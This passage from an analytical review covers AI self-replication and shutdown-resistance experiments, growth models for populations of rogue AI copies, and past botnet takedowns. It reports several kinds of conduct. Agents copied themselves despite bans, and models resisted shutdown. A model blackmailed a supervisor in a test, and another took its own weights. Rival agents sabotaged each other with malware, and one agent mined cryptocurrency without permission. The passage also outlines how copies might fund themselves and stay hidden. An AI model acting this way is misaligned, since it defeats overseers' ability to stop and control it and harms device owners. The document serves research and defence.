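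The two publications also give different figures for Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues list excess copying in 70 percent of trials with step-by-step reasoning and 40 percent without it, while the technical report has these the other way round. The risk score that Zhang and colleagues calculate shows that the technical report has the right order. The score is the copying rate multiplied by the average of the excess rate and a scaled count of copies that cannot exceed 1. Qwen3-32B copied itself in every trial, so an excess rate of 40 percent could give a score of at most 0.70. Zhang and colleagues report 0.85 for the version without reasoning, so its excess rate must be 70 percent. This fits their conclusion that reasoning reduces excess copying, although four trials in ten against seven is weak evidence by itself.

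The first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats the decision to copy as the agent's own because the instructions never ask for it. But the instructions come close to asking, since they tell the agent that it is a service on a Kubernetes cluster and must act if the service struggles. A human administrator in that position would add instances. The busy-service task was complete only once the agent had expanded to at least three instances, so a model could not complete it without copying itself. With commercial models such as Claude, a new instance had no weights of its own and only sent requests to the same hosted model.

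Zhang and colleagues then changed the busy-service instructions for four models. When they forbade the agent to use cluster resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini did so in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still copied itself in nine. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials despite the ban, which contradicts the researchers' statement that the Claude models complied perfectly. It never made more copies than the task needed. The ban conflicted with the agent's instruction to restore the service, and Sonnet 4 prioritised restoring the service.

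Next, Zhang and colleagues kept the ban and added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. Copying by o4-mini rose from two trials to three, and the rates for the other three models did not change. One extra trial in ten cannot support their claim of a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. The ban is more informative than the threat, because it shows that some models break an explicit restriction to finish a job even when nobody has threatened them.

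### Agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also studied agents that had not been threatened with shutdown. The researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none of the instances knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

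Every model tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Some agents locked the others out of the machine, and some used self-replicating malware against their rivals. The malware copied code that the agents had written, not the models themselves.

The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes one agent first shut out the others before relenting. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents gave up the work their user had assigned.

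The prompt did not ask for this hostility, although the set-up guaranteed that no agent could succeed while the others kept working. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, which makes it more relevant to deployed systems than an invented threat would be. An agent that defends its work this way might well be hard to stop, even if it did not value its own survival. The truces suggest that a model can learn of a conflict and back down without a person stepping in.

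### Prompts that mention survival or resources

Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes recent work by Xudong Pan of Fudan University, whose group ran the earlier copying tests. With "a little bit of prompting", models broke into remote computers and chose to copy themselves there to get more resources, without further human help. This comes closer to suggesting an escape than the cluster experiments did, because the agents took over machines that nobody had given them. How much of this was the models' own choice depends on what the prompting contained. If an agent was prompted to find more computing power, copying itself was one way to follow that instruction.

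Wired also reports that the models that copied themselves in the group's 2025 test had received prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". These prompts told the models to survive, even if the models had to work out how, so the result is poor evidence that they would tend to copy themselves without such an instruction.

Some tests give a model both a reason to resist being shut down or replaced and a way to do so. Before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic gave it fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and the model resorted to blackmail. Air and colleagues cite a study by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

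The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) steers the model even more strongly. It offers two choices and asks the model for both the thoughts it would show to users and its "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". A model with no hidden motive must either repeat itself or invent one. Models learn from text that includes many stories about machines with secret plans, so an invented motive would probably sound much like a real one.

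### Palisade's shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested more directly whether models let people switch them off, as Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned each one partway through that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

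OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent with a clearer instruction that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 percent with an instruction that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

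Thorstad warns against reading much into one study of one harmless task, and notes that the problem was largely limited to a single model. The second point is true when the instruction was clear, but under the original wording, three models from two companies resisted almost every time.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials for each version of the instructions.

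| Version of the test | Trials in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no advance word of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message might appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
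| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

These figures are not comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around harmlessly. The third version both stated the priority and explained what to do, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

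The last two versions are the most useful for telling the explanations apart. A model that valued its own survival should have been less willing to comply when faced with permanent deletion, and it would still have had a reason to resist after finishing the maths. The model complied every time in both versions, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 trials of each version.

Palisade's clearer prompts had worked less well than Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own set-up and confirmed that they were less effective. It concluded that the models were very sensitive to wording, which made this a poor test for any mild preference for survival. It did not claim that its own instructions would work everywhere.

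### An instrumental drive or a task taken literally

Both sides of the dispute largely agree that the models in these shutdown tests were trying to finish their work, but they disagree about how worrying that is.

The argument for worrying about this is called instrumental convergence. An agent can seldom achieve a goal after someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. Thorstad describes Elliott Thornley's formal version, in which an agent can interfere with its own shutdown button. Suppose shutdown has probability *g* if the agent does nothing and a lower probability *f* if it interferes, and the agent values carrying on at *U* and being shut down at *P*. Interfering raises the agent's expected value by (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*), which is positive whenever it would rather carry on.

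Thornley assumes that the agent does not mind having tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that does mind, with an aversion of strength *c*, will tamper only if it gains more than *c* by doing so. Such an agent may prefer to carry on and still stop on request, which Thorstad compares to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. In these terms, Google DeepMind's clearest instructions increased the model's aversion to resisting, while letting it finish its task first removed most of what it could gain by resisting.

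Thorstad also objects that an agent may have several goals at once, and that respect for what people want could outweigh its reason to keep running. Only tests can show whether it does in a given model.

A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that the results are consistent with instrumental convergence: the model can infer that avoiding shutdown would help it complete its task, but for now it gives priority to explicit instructions. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, and the critic expected more training on long tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the investigators replied that trying to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of that general tendency.

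An agent that resists being stopped only to finish its task should stop when the task ends or when someone makes the priorities clear. But many real tasks have no end. An agent whose job is to keep a service available always has a reason to keep running, so in practice it could be as persistent as one that wanted to survive.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports two cases in which the agent in the Toronto-led worm set its copy to restart if someone stopped it. Neither the harness nor the prompt included an instruction to do this, and it did not count towards success. The agent's general aim of keeping a working copy is probably enough to explain it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) interprets the wider evidence similarly, concluding that self-preserving behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing a goal and that no experiment has shown a survival drive like an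 animal's.

A third explanation is that the model is playing a role. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts produced more self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and that prompts constraining the model's role reduced it in most models. It attributes the language to the human writing that models learn from, in which people facing death plead and make excuses. This explanation is persuasive for what models write about themselves, but it explains less in the maths tests, where the prompts contained little drama and the most dramatic version produced perfect compliance.

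Another way to separate the explanations is to swap the model's role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare a deployed system with a possible replacement, telling them in some trials that they are the deployed system and in others that they are the replacement. As the deployed system, models tended to favour themselves when the replacement was only slightly better. As the replacement, most favoured themselves if they had any advantage. Caution about changing a working system could explain the first result but not the second, and the researchers also checked for it with a neutral control. The bias faded as the performance gap grew. This is better evidence of favouritism than a test built on a dramatic shutdown story, but a model could still be arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned to it.

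Overall, the experiments that change the instructions favour the task-based explanation of the shutdown results. They do not rule out a weak preference for survival or show whether stronger models will keep putting instructions first.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

These rates don't measure how often deployed agents behave this way. The 88 to 95 percent in Palisade's test applies to one arrangement of maths problems, and adding a few words changed the rate almost completely. Users' instructions vary widely, and many are as ambiguous as the ones that led to this behaviour in tests.

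A perfect score is also less reassuring when a model is widely used. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. If a model resisted being stopped once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions would miss it about 90 percent of the time, but a million sessions would contain about 100 cases.

Models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In a third of the trials where Gemini did not comply under the original instructions, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures when Gemini had advance notice, but its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 89 percent of them. Signs of a test could make a model resist more than it would in real use, if resisting might be the solution, or behave better, if its behaviour appears to be monitored.

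Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real deployments. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed on it had opposite results. The ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Like most of the tests described here, the review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models people now use.

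Evidence from real use is scarce. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that Anthropic had not seen the blackmail from its experiment in practice, but the company took about seven months to find one of its own break-ins. Some agents that attacked Hugging Face volunteered to end their own runs, which counts against a general survival drive in those models.

Researchers could make the tasks more realistic and the instructions less suggestive, but they would have to let an agent try to copy itself across the open internet to learn whether it would. Uuk and colleagues therefore think that strong evidence about the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to gather responsibly, and that a lack of such evidence should not count as a sign of safety.

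## Models of how a population of AI copies would grow or die out

Whether an AI system copies itself on orders or unasked, the number of copies depends on how fast they multiply and how fast people remove them. The simplest model of this has one equation, which epidemiologists also use for infections that leave no immunity:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

*N* is the number of running copies, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. *b* is the rate at which one copy makes new ones when plenty of machines are free, and *d* is the rate at which copies disappear because somebody removes them or their machine fails. *K* is the number of machines within reach that could run a copy, so 1 − N/K is the share of them still free. Once copies occupy half the machines, half of all attempts to make a new copy fail because the target machine already has one.

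### The threshold for growth

At first almost every machine is free, so 1 − N/K is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dN/dt = (b − d)N. The population then grows exponentially if b/d exceeds 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A copy lasts 1/d days on average and makes *b* new copies a day, so b/d is the average number of copies it makes in its lifetime. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a slow network of infected devices could keep growing if each infected enough others, which in this model means more than one on average.

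Growth slows as free machines run out, and stops when new copies only replace those that people remove. At that point b(1 − N/K) = d, so N = K(1 − d/b).

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Each copy makes a new one every four days, which is within the range of set-up times Anthropic estimated for a mid-sized model on television boxes. The two columns differ only in how quickly people remove the copies.

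| | Removal after 14 days on average | Removal after 3 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made in a lifetime (b/d) | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| Early growth | Doubles about every 3.9 days | Halves about every 8.3 days |
| Where it settles | 71% of reachable machines | Zero |
| Chance that the line from a single copy dies out | 29% | 100% |

The last row allows for chance, which the equation leaves out. Even in a population that should grow, somebody may remove the first copy before it has made another. If copying and removal happen at random at constant rates, the line from one copy dies out with probability d/b. If ten copies were released independently, all ten lines would die out only about four times in a million.

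The equation favours growth in one respect, because it assumes that a new copy can start multiplying at once. If making a copy always took exactly four days, only 26 percent of systems removed after three days on average would last long enough to finish their first. Each system would make an average of about 0.36 copies in its lifetime instead of 0.75. With removal after 14 days on average, the figure would fall from 3.5 to about 3.0.

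It also assumes that a machine can be reinfected as soon as somebody cleans it. If owners also fix the weakness, *K* shrinks with every removal, and an outbreak that started above the threshold can still die out. Fixing machines in advance helps even more when copies look for targets at random, because more of their attempts fail and *b* falls too. At a ratio of 3.5, protecting just over 71 percent of the machines would then stop growth.

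TechRadar describes a trade-off between stealth and speed. In this model, a worm that halves its copying rate to avoid detection makes more copies in its lifetime only if it survives more than twice as long.

### Palisade's hours and Anthropic's days

Palisade Research built a public simulator from the copying times and success rates in its experiments. The Decoder reports that in this simulation Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade calls this figure an upper limit.

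A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Air and colleagues found that making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 percent of the time, the population multiplies by 1.81 in each round. After 16 rounds, or twelve hours, it has grown by a factor of 1.81¹⁶, which is about 13,300. This assumes that no copies are removed (*d* is zero) and that there is no shortage of machines (*K* is infinite).

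Assuming that success rate is as generous as assuming unlimited targets, because the Qwen model that Opus installed succeeded in only 19 percent of its attacks. If the original Opus agent kept attacking at its own rate and all the copies attacked at Qwen's, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. The 13,000 Qwen models would also need 26,000 H100 chips, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors.

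Anthropic's researchers expected much slower growth. The company's post on the television boxes, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), gives a possible doubling time of "days".

| | Palisade's simulator | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one copy | Two data-centre chips, for the model Opus installed | 15 television boxes, for the Gemma model |
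| Time | 30 to 60 minutes for the whole copy | 71 to 150 hours to set up the Gemma model |
| Targets | Known addresses and weak defences, in unlimited supply | Household devices, with about two million in the largest case |

Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from hardware speed. Setting up the Gemma model takes roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a modest speed for a data-centre chip, that would take between 33 and 70 minutes, which is close to Palisade's figure.

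Splitting a model across several boxes also makes each copy more fragile. If each box drops out once every 30 days on average, a group of 15 loses one every two days. Without spares, the copy would stop before it could set up another copy. A worm could keep spare boxes for each part of the model, but each copy would then need more boxes.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years", even at the fastest set-up time of 28 hours. But the copies would work in parallel. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or less than 25 days at 28 hours each, if every attempt succeeds and nobody removes any copies. Slow copying gives defenders time at the beginning, but it doesn't keep the population small if nobody intervenes.

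Neither group measured *b* on the open internet. To make one new copy there, a system would have to find a target, break into it and set up the model, and some attempts would fail at each stage. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. His objection is too sweeping, because GLM-5.2 did spread a smaller model from device to device, but it is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's set-up times as a growth rate.

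Zhou and Freeman nevertheless expect a future "awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. They say this prediction goes beyond their experiments. For it to come true, copies would have to survive long enough to replace themselves, even where people are trying to remove them.

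### Rogue replication, step by step

These calculations assume that copies hijack their machines, but the copies could also rent them. Renting matters for the "rogue replication" that METR analysed in 2024. To keep running without an operator, agents would have to obtain a model's weights, earn or steal money, buy computing power with it, and stay hidden, perhaps by splitting into many small clusters. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the RepliBench tests into similar categories.

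Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has changed the assessment of the first step most. Anyone can now download Qwen3.6-27B, which can break into a weak server and copy itself, so an agent no longer has to steal weights to get a model with this ability. Stealing a closed frontier model is still a separate problem, and *Personality self replicators* notes that some companies have begun to introduce safeguards against such theft.

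There is some evidence that a model might try to take its own weights. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others on Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers had trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model took its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. This is evidence that the model was willing to do so in a situation designed to provoke it, but it is little evidence of whether a model could get past a company's real defences.

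Earning money honestly has turned out to be hard. Renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B costs about $24 to $48 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. The one OpenLife agent with any independent income earned $5 in about twelve weeks, or six cents a day. It would have needed 400 to 800 times that income to keep one such copy running, and more to start a second. In the growth equation, a rented copy that runs out of money counts as a removal, even if nobody was looking for it.

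Theft is a more promising source of income, and agents working for attackers already collect passwords and wallet keys. In a December 2025 study mentioned by Live Science, scientists linked with Alibaba said an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining needs no customers, but an agent that mines on its own processor has less capacity to run its model.

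The third step, buying computing power, was already easier for models in 2025 than setting up copies on the machines, according to UK AISI, the institute behind RepliBench. This step may also be unnecessary, since a worm that runs its model on its victims' processors, as the Toronto-led one was designed to do, doesn't need to buy computing power. Jack Clark called such programs "self-sustaining AI viruses".

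Agents that rent chips need to pass as ordinary customers. Keeping them out would mean checking everyone who rents a few powerful chips, including many legitimate businesses.

The new evidence is most mixed on whether copies could stay hidden. Smaller models can run on smaller clusters. A copy that needs one chip can run on an ordinary-looking server, and finding it need not reveal where the others are. While OpenAI was trying to shut down every running version of its research model, it overlooked one on its own computers for six days. But METR judged in 2026 that small rogue deployments inside AI companies would not have survived a serious response. Small clusters also have to communicate to share money or stolen keys, and defenders who find one cluster can look for the same keys and addresses elsewhere.

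The number of copies also depends on the size of the model. In a discussion of *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, one participant estimates that there could be at most a few million rogue AIs with about human-level ability on many tasks, because each would need so much hardware. The same chips could run far more copies of a smaller model, but each would be less capable.

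### Two million boxes and 40 processors

Anthropic's largest hypothetical case, a botnet the size of Kimwolf, shows how little a large population might be able to do. At 15 boxes per copy, its two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. The Czech site Volny reports that Anthropic estimated the boxes' combined computing power to be equal to that of at most about 40 H100 processors.

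At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second, 133,000 copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens per second. Anthropic's comparison therefore implies that one H100 produces about 1,300 tokens per second when it handles many requests at once. The comparison gives a maximum, partly because boxes in different homes would be slower than those on Anthropic's local network.

Forty H100s would fit in five ordinary AI servers, and anyone could rent that many for roughly $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give for a pair. A worm that took over one server with eight H100s would gain a fifth of the computing power it could get from two million boxes.

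The botnet would also be slow at tasks whose steps must be done in order. An H100 can answer one difficult request quickly, but a group of 15 boxes would need about three days to produce 100,000 tokens. Adding more groups would not speed up that reasoning, because the extra groups could work only on separate tasks, such as examining thousands of different targets. Volny reports that Anthropic compares the scenario to simple organisms or a swarm of fruit flies.

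TechRadar mentions Anthropic's idea that a worm could fund itself by selling inference through a freelancing service. At the same rental prices, each 15-box copy's output would be worth two or three cents a day. This might still be profit, because the victims would pay for the electricity, but it would not buy much more hardware.

A large botnet can still do harm, because botnets do much of their damage without any AI. In 2016 attackers used routers and cameras in the Mirai botnet to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. According to Engadget, the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and knocked Amazon, GitHub, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. The cameras had almost no spare computing power, but each had an internet connection. The number of copies is therefore a fair guide to how much traffic a botnet could send and how many places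 defenders would have to clean, but a poor guide to how well the botnet could plan.

### Whether copied models can evolve

The equation treats *b* and *d* as fixed, but they would change if copies could evolve. Natural selection needs reproduction, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how many offspring each individual leaves. If some copies spread faster or lasted longer than others, and passed that advantage on, their descendants would gradually come to make up most of the population.

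Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that the most obvious method of copying, duplicating a file of weights, normally produces an exact copy, so there is no variation for selection to act on. The ten-thousandth copy of Qwen would be no better at spreading than the first if it had the same harness and instructions.

Hintze therefore tested methods that allow errors, using tiny language models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In the first method, the model outputs a memorised text that serves as its genome. The text is a program that builds a new model and trains it on the same text until the new model can output it too. Errors in the output are the mutations. The environment runs the program but does not determine what the offspring will be.

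The first such model produced 20 offspring texts in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of these were exact copies. All the others were fatally damaged, because nearly any change to a short program breaks it. When Hintze added comments that the program ignores, mutations in the comments passed harmlessly from parent to child.

To test whether selection could improve a model, Hintze started again with a deliberately poor copier and added settings to its genome that could mutate without breaking the program. In a population of 100 competing for a fixed budget of computing power, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent over 16 generations. The improvement came from two mutations, one that widened the network and one that made it learn faster.

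An earlier population had gone extinct because Hintze selected for speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its offspring was the fastest, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation. For the same reason, *b* in the growth equation should count only copies that can make further copies. Most of Palisade's trials counted any copy that answered a request.

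Selection could also teach these models a new task. One line of descent learned to control a simple simulated agent that catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones, and reached a perfect score after 107 steps. Whatever was not under selection decayed, and in another line, which carried 100 facts, the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them after 300 steps.

Methods closer to real language models worked less well. When the weights were the genome and the model's own program mutated them, populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and stalled. Hintze also trained a new model on the output of a small real one, Qwen3-0.6B. The new model learned the genome almost perfectly but only part of the original's knowledge, and the training took billions of tokens and days of processor time. Hintze concludes that copying a large model this way is technically and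 economically infeasible for now, and that covert copying of a large model would be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs.

Selection may also stop a population of AI copies from evolving. Because most mutations are harmful, selection favours accurate copying, and a language model, unlike any organism, can copy itself without errors. A population that did so would keep the abilities it had at that point, along with any weaknesses that defenders had learned to exploit.

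A model could also copy its weights and then train the copy on a body of text that can vary, a method Hintze did not test. *Persona self replication experiment* describes something similar. A chatbot personality, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and access to training services, directed the training of an ordinary GPT-4o to take on that personality. It did the same with Llama-70B, though less faithfully. The training worked better when the personality specified what to preserve than when the researchers chose. This is inheritance with variation, but showing evolution would take many generations of competing copies.

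Agents can also pass on notes, prompts and code. Digital Trends compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. In Anthropic's tests, such notes initially raised the rate of successful set-ups from 45 to 61 percent. If they raised *b* in the same proportion, the shrinking population in the example would go from 0.75 copies per lifetime to just over 1 and begin to grow.

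The copies would have to learn quickly, however. If each makes 0.75 further copies on average, a line that starts from one copy produces an average of only four systems, including the first, before it dies out. That leaves little time to accumulate useful notes, unless someone releases many copies at once or the notes remain on a server after the copies that wrote them are gone.

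## What has stopped running copies, and what might

There is no published case of anyone removing an AI worm from real networks. The closest precedent is ordinary botnets, which also run on machines without their owners' knowledge. A remedy can push a population of copies below the growth threshold by making new copies rarer or removing existing ones sooner. Past botnet clean-ups give some idea of which remedies did either, and for how long.

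### Cutting off customers infected with Mirai

Mirai mostly infected cameras, routers and other devices in people's homes. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found that more than 87 percent of infected addresses were on home broadband networks. Only the internet providers knew which customers those addresses belonged to.

The researchers worked with a European provider with several million customers. The provider placed infected customers in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that reached only 41 approved sites, such as online banks and antivirus companies. Anyone who tried to open another page saw a notice explaining how to remove the infection. Customers could get out by filling in a form about what they had done, by asking the provider's staff for help, or by waiting 30 days.

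Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined the customer and sent an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Sent an email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

To see which customers were still infected, the researchers used decoy devices, abuse reports and a block of about 300,000 unused internet addresses, which Mirai would contact while scanning for new devices to infect. They counted a customer as clean only if no sign of infection reappeared in the three weeks after the 14 days.

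Quarantine did better than doing nothing by 18 points, but the groups were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 33 points. The emails had no detectable effect.

So many infections disappeared without any notice partly because Mirai does not survive a restart, so unplugging a camera removes the malware. In the group that the provider left alone, about 37 percent of infections disappeared within an hour. On the provider's business network, where customers probably restart their devices less often, only 58 percent were clean after 14 days.

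Restarting a device does not fix the weakness that let Mirai in, and in laboratory tests Mirai reinfected real devices within minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only five showed signs of reinfection over the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain this satisfactorily. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on their computers, which were not the infected devices.

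An AI copy might not disappear so easily. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, lists an Android version of the Kimwolf botnet that restarts with the device. An AI worm could do the same if its weights were saved in the device's storage. The 74 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many AI copies would disappear without intervention. Quarantine is more likely to work on AI copies too, because it also blocks the traffic that a copy needs to spread, to query a model elsewhere or to work with the other boxes that hold parts of its model.

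The 92 percent applies only to customers whose infections the provider knew about. The provider relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation whose reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see. If the provider had quarantined that tenth and the rest had cleared at the same rate as the untreated group, the overall share clean after 14 days would have risen from 74 to about 76 percent. Finding more infections would have helped far more than improving the quarantine.

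Çetin and colleagues also expected quarantine to be hard to expand, because providers have little incentive to offer it. A provider has to pay staff to deal with customers it has cut off, while a botnet mostly harms other people. Even in this study, the walled garden was sometimes full.

### How Kimwolf passed two million devices

Kimwolf began in 2025 as an offshoot of an older botnet called Aisuru. On January 2, 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs's site reported that the security company Synthient could see more than two million infected devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). About two-thirds were Android TV boxes.

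The botnet spread through residential proxy networks, which rent out household internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from a home. The proxy software is often hidden in free apps or preinstalled on cheap TV boxes. IPIDEA, the largest of these networks, failed to stop its customers from reaching other devices in the same home. Many of those devices shipped with a maintenance feature switched on that gave anyone on the home network full control without a password. The household's firewall did not block the attackers because they were already inside the home network.

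Defenders disrupted the Kimwolf botnet twice in December 2025 by taking down the web domains used to control it. After one takedown effort, it recovered from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days, according to Benjamin Brundage, the founder of Synthient. The attackers still had access to the same home networks after losing their servers.

Brundage had better results from closing the route Kimwolf used to spread. He warned IPIDEA and ten other proxy companies about the weakness on December 17, and IPIDEA appears to have fixed it before he published it on January 2. According to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), publication slowed Kimwolf "somewhat", but several other botnets then copied its method. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports that Google acted against IPIDEA's domains later in January.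 In July, Brundage told Krebs on Security (2026) that companies reselling the big networks' connections had been far slower to respond.

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany moved against Kimwolf and three other botnets. Together the four comprised more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man accused of running Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026).

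But the operators had already responded to the December takedowns. On February 3, Unit 42 found a new version that looked up its control servers through a public blockchain, where no domain company can delete the entry. It also had a backup on the anonymity network Tor. Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*, points out that this version was running before the March seizure, so the seizure hit a design the operators were already replacing.

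Other botnets have returned to the same kind of box. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) describes the third version of an operation that researchers first found in 2023 on about 74,000 devices. The second version, in 2025, covered more than ten million. The third reused parts of the first two and kept its software in several places, so blocking one source did not stop the downloads.

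### Which remedies reach which systems

Kimwolf had a human operator and central servers, but an AI system might have neither. How well a remedy works depends mainly on where the model runs and who controls the machine.

| Remedy | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented machines | Open-weight model on hijacked machines | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking keys and accounts | Stops the agent until it finds other access | Works if the cloud company closes the rental account | No effect on the model | Stolen keys, or a switch to another provider |
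| Cutting off or patching machines | Stops the harness on that machine | Stops that copy | Stops that copy, and patching prevents its return by the same route | Copies that nobody finds, and machines that nobody maintains |
| Checking who rents computing power | Little effect, because a harness can run on almost any computer | Can prevent a copy from starting | No effect | Hijacked accounts, willing helpers and lax providers |
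| Removing default passwords | Protects machines the agent attacks | Protects machines the agent attacks | Leaves fewer machines to hijack | Devices already sold, and other weaknesses |
| Shutting down the operator's own servers | Stops the agent if its harness runs there | Stops copies that wait for orders | Stops copies that wait for orders | Copies that choose their own next steps |

**Revoking keys and accounts** is the quickest way to stop a hosted model. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the day of the US government's order. The order arrived late on a Friday afternoon and cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The government can therefore have a hosted model withdrawn within hours without explaining the danger.

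But a commenter on *Personality self replicators* observes that an agent may be able to switch models almost as easily as it changes its prompt. An attacker who relies on LLMjacking may also hold hundreds more stolen keys.

Developers can also halt their own work. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but it covers only jobs on computers OpenAI controls.

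None of this works on open weights that people have already downloaded, because the program that runs them does not need to contact the developer for permission. If the developer stops offering the model, existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Air and colleagues found that a copy needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete. Taking a model off Hugging Face would have blocked only the agents that downloaded the weights from there, and even those could have copied the files from the previous machine.

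**Cutting off or patching machines** works on every kind of system, because the model and the harness both need a computer. It is also the most laborious remedy, because defenders have to find each copy, and a machine they clean without patching can be reinfected.

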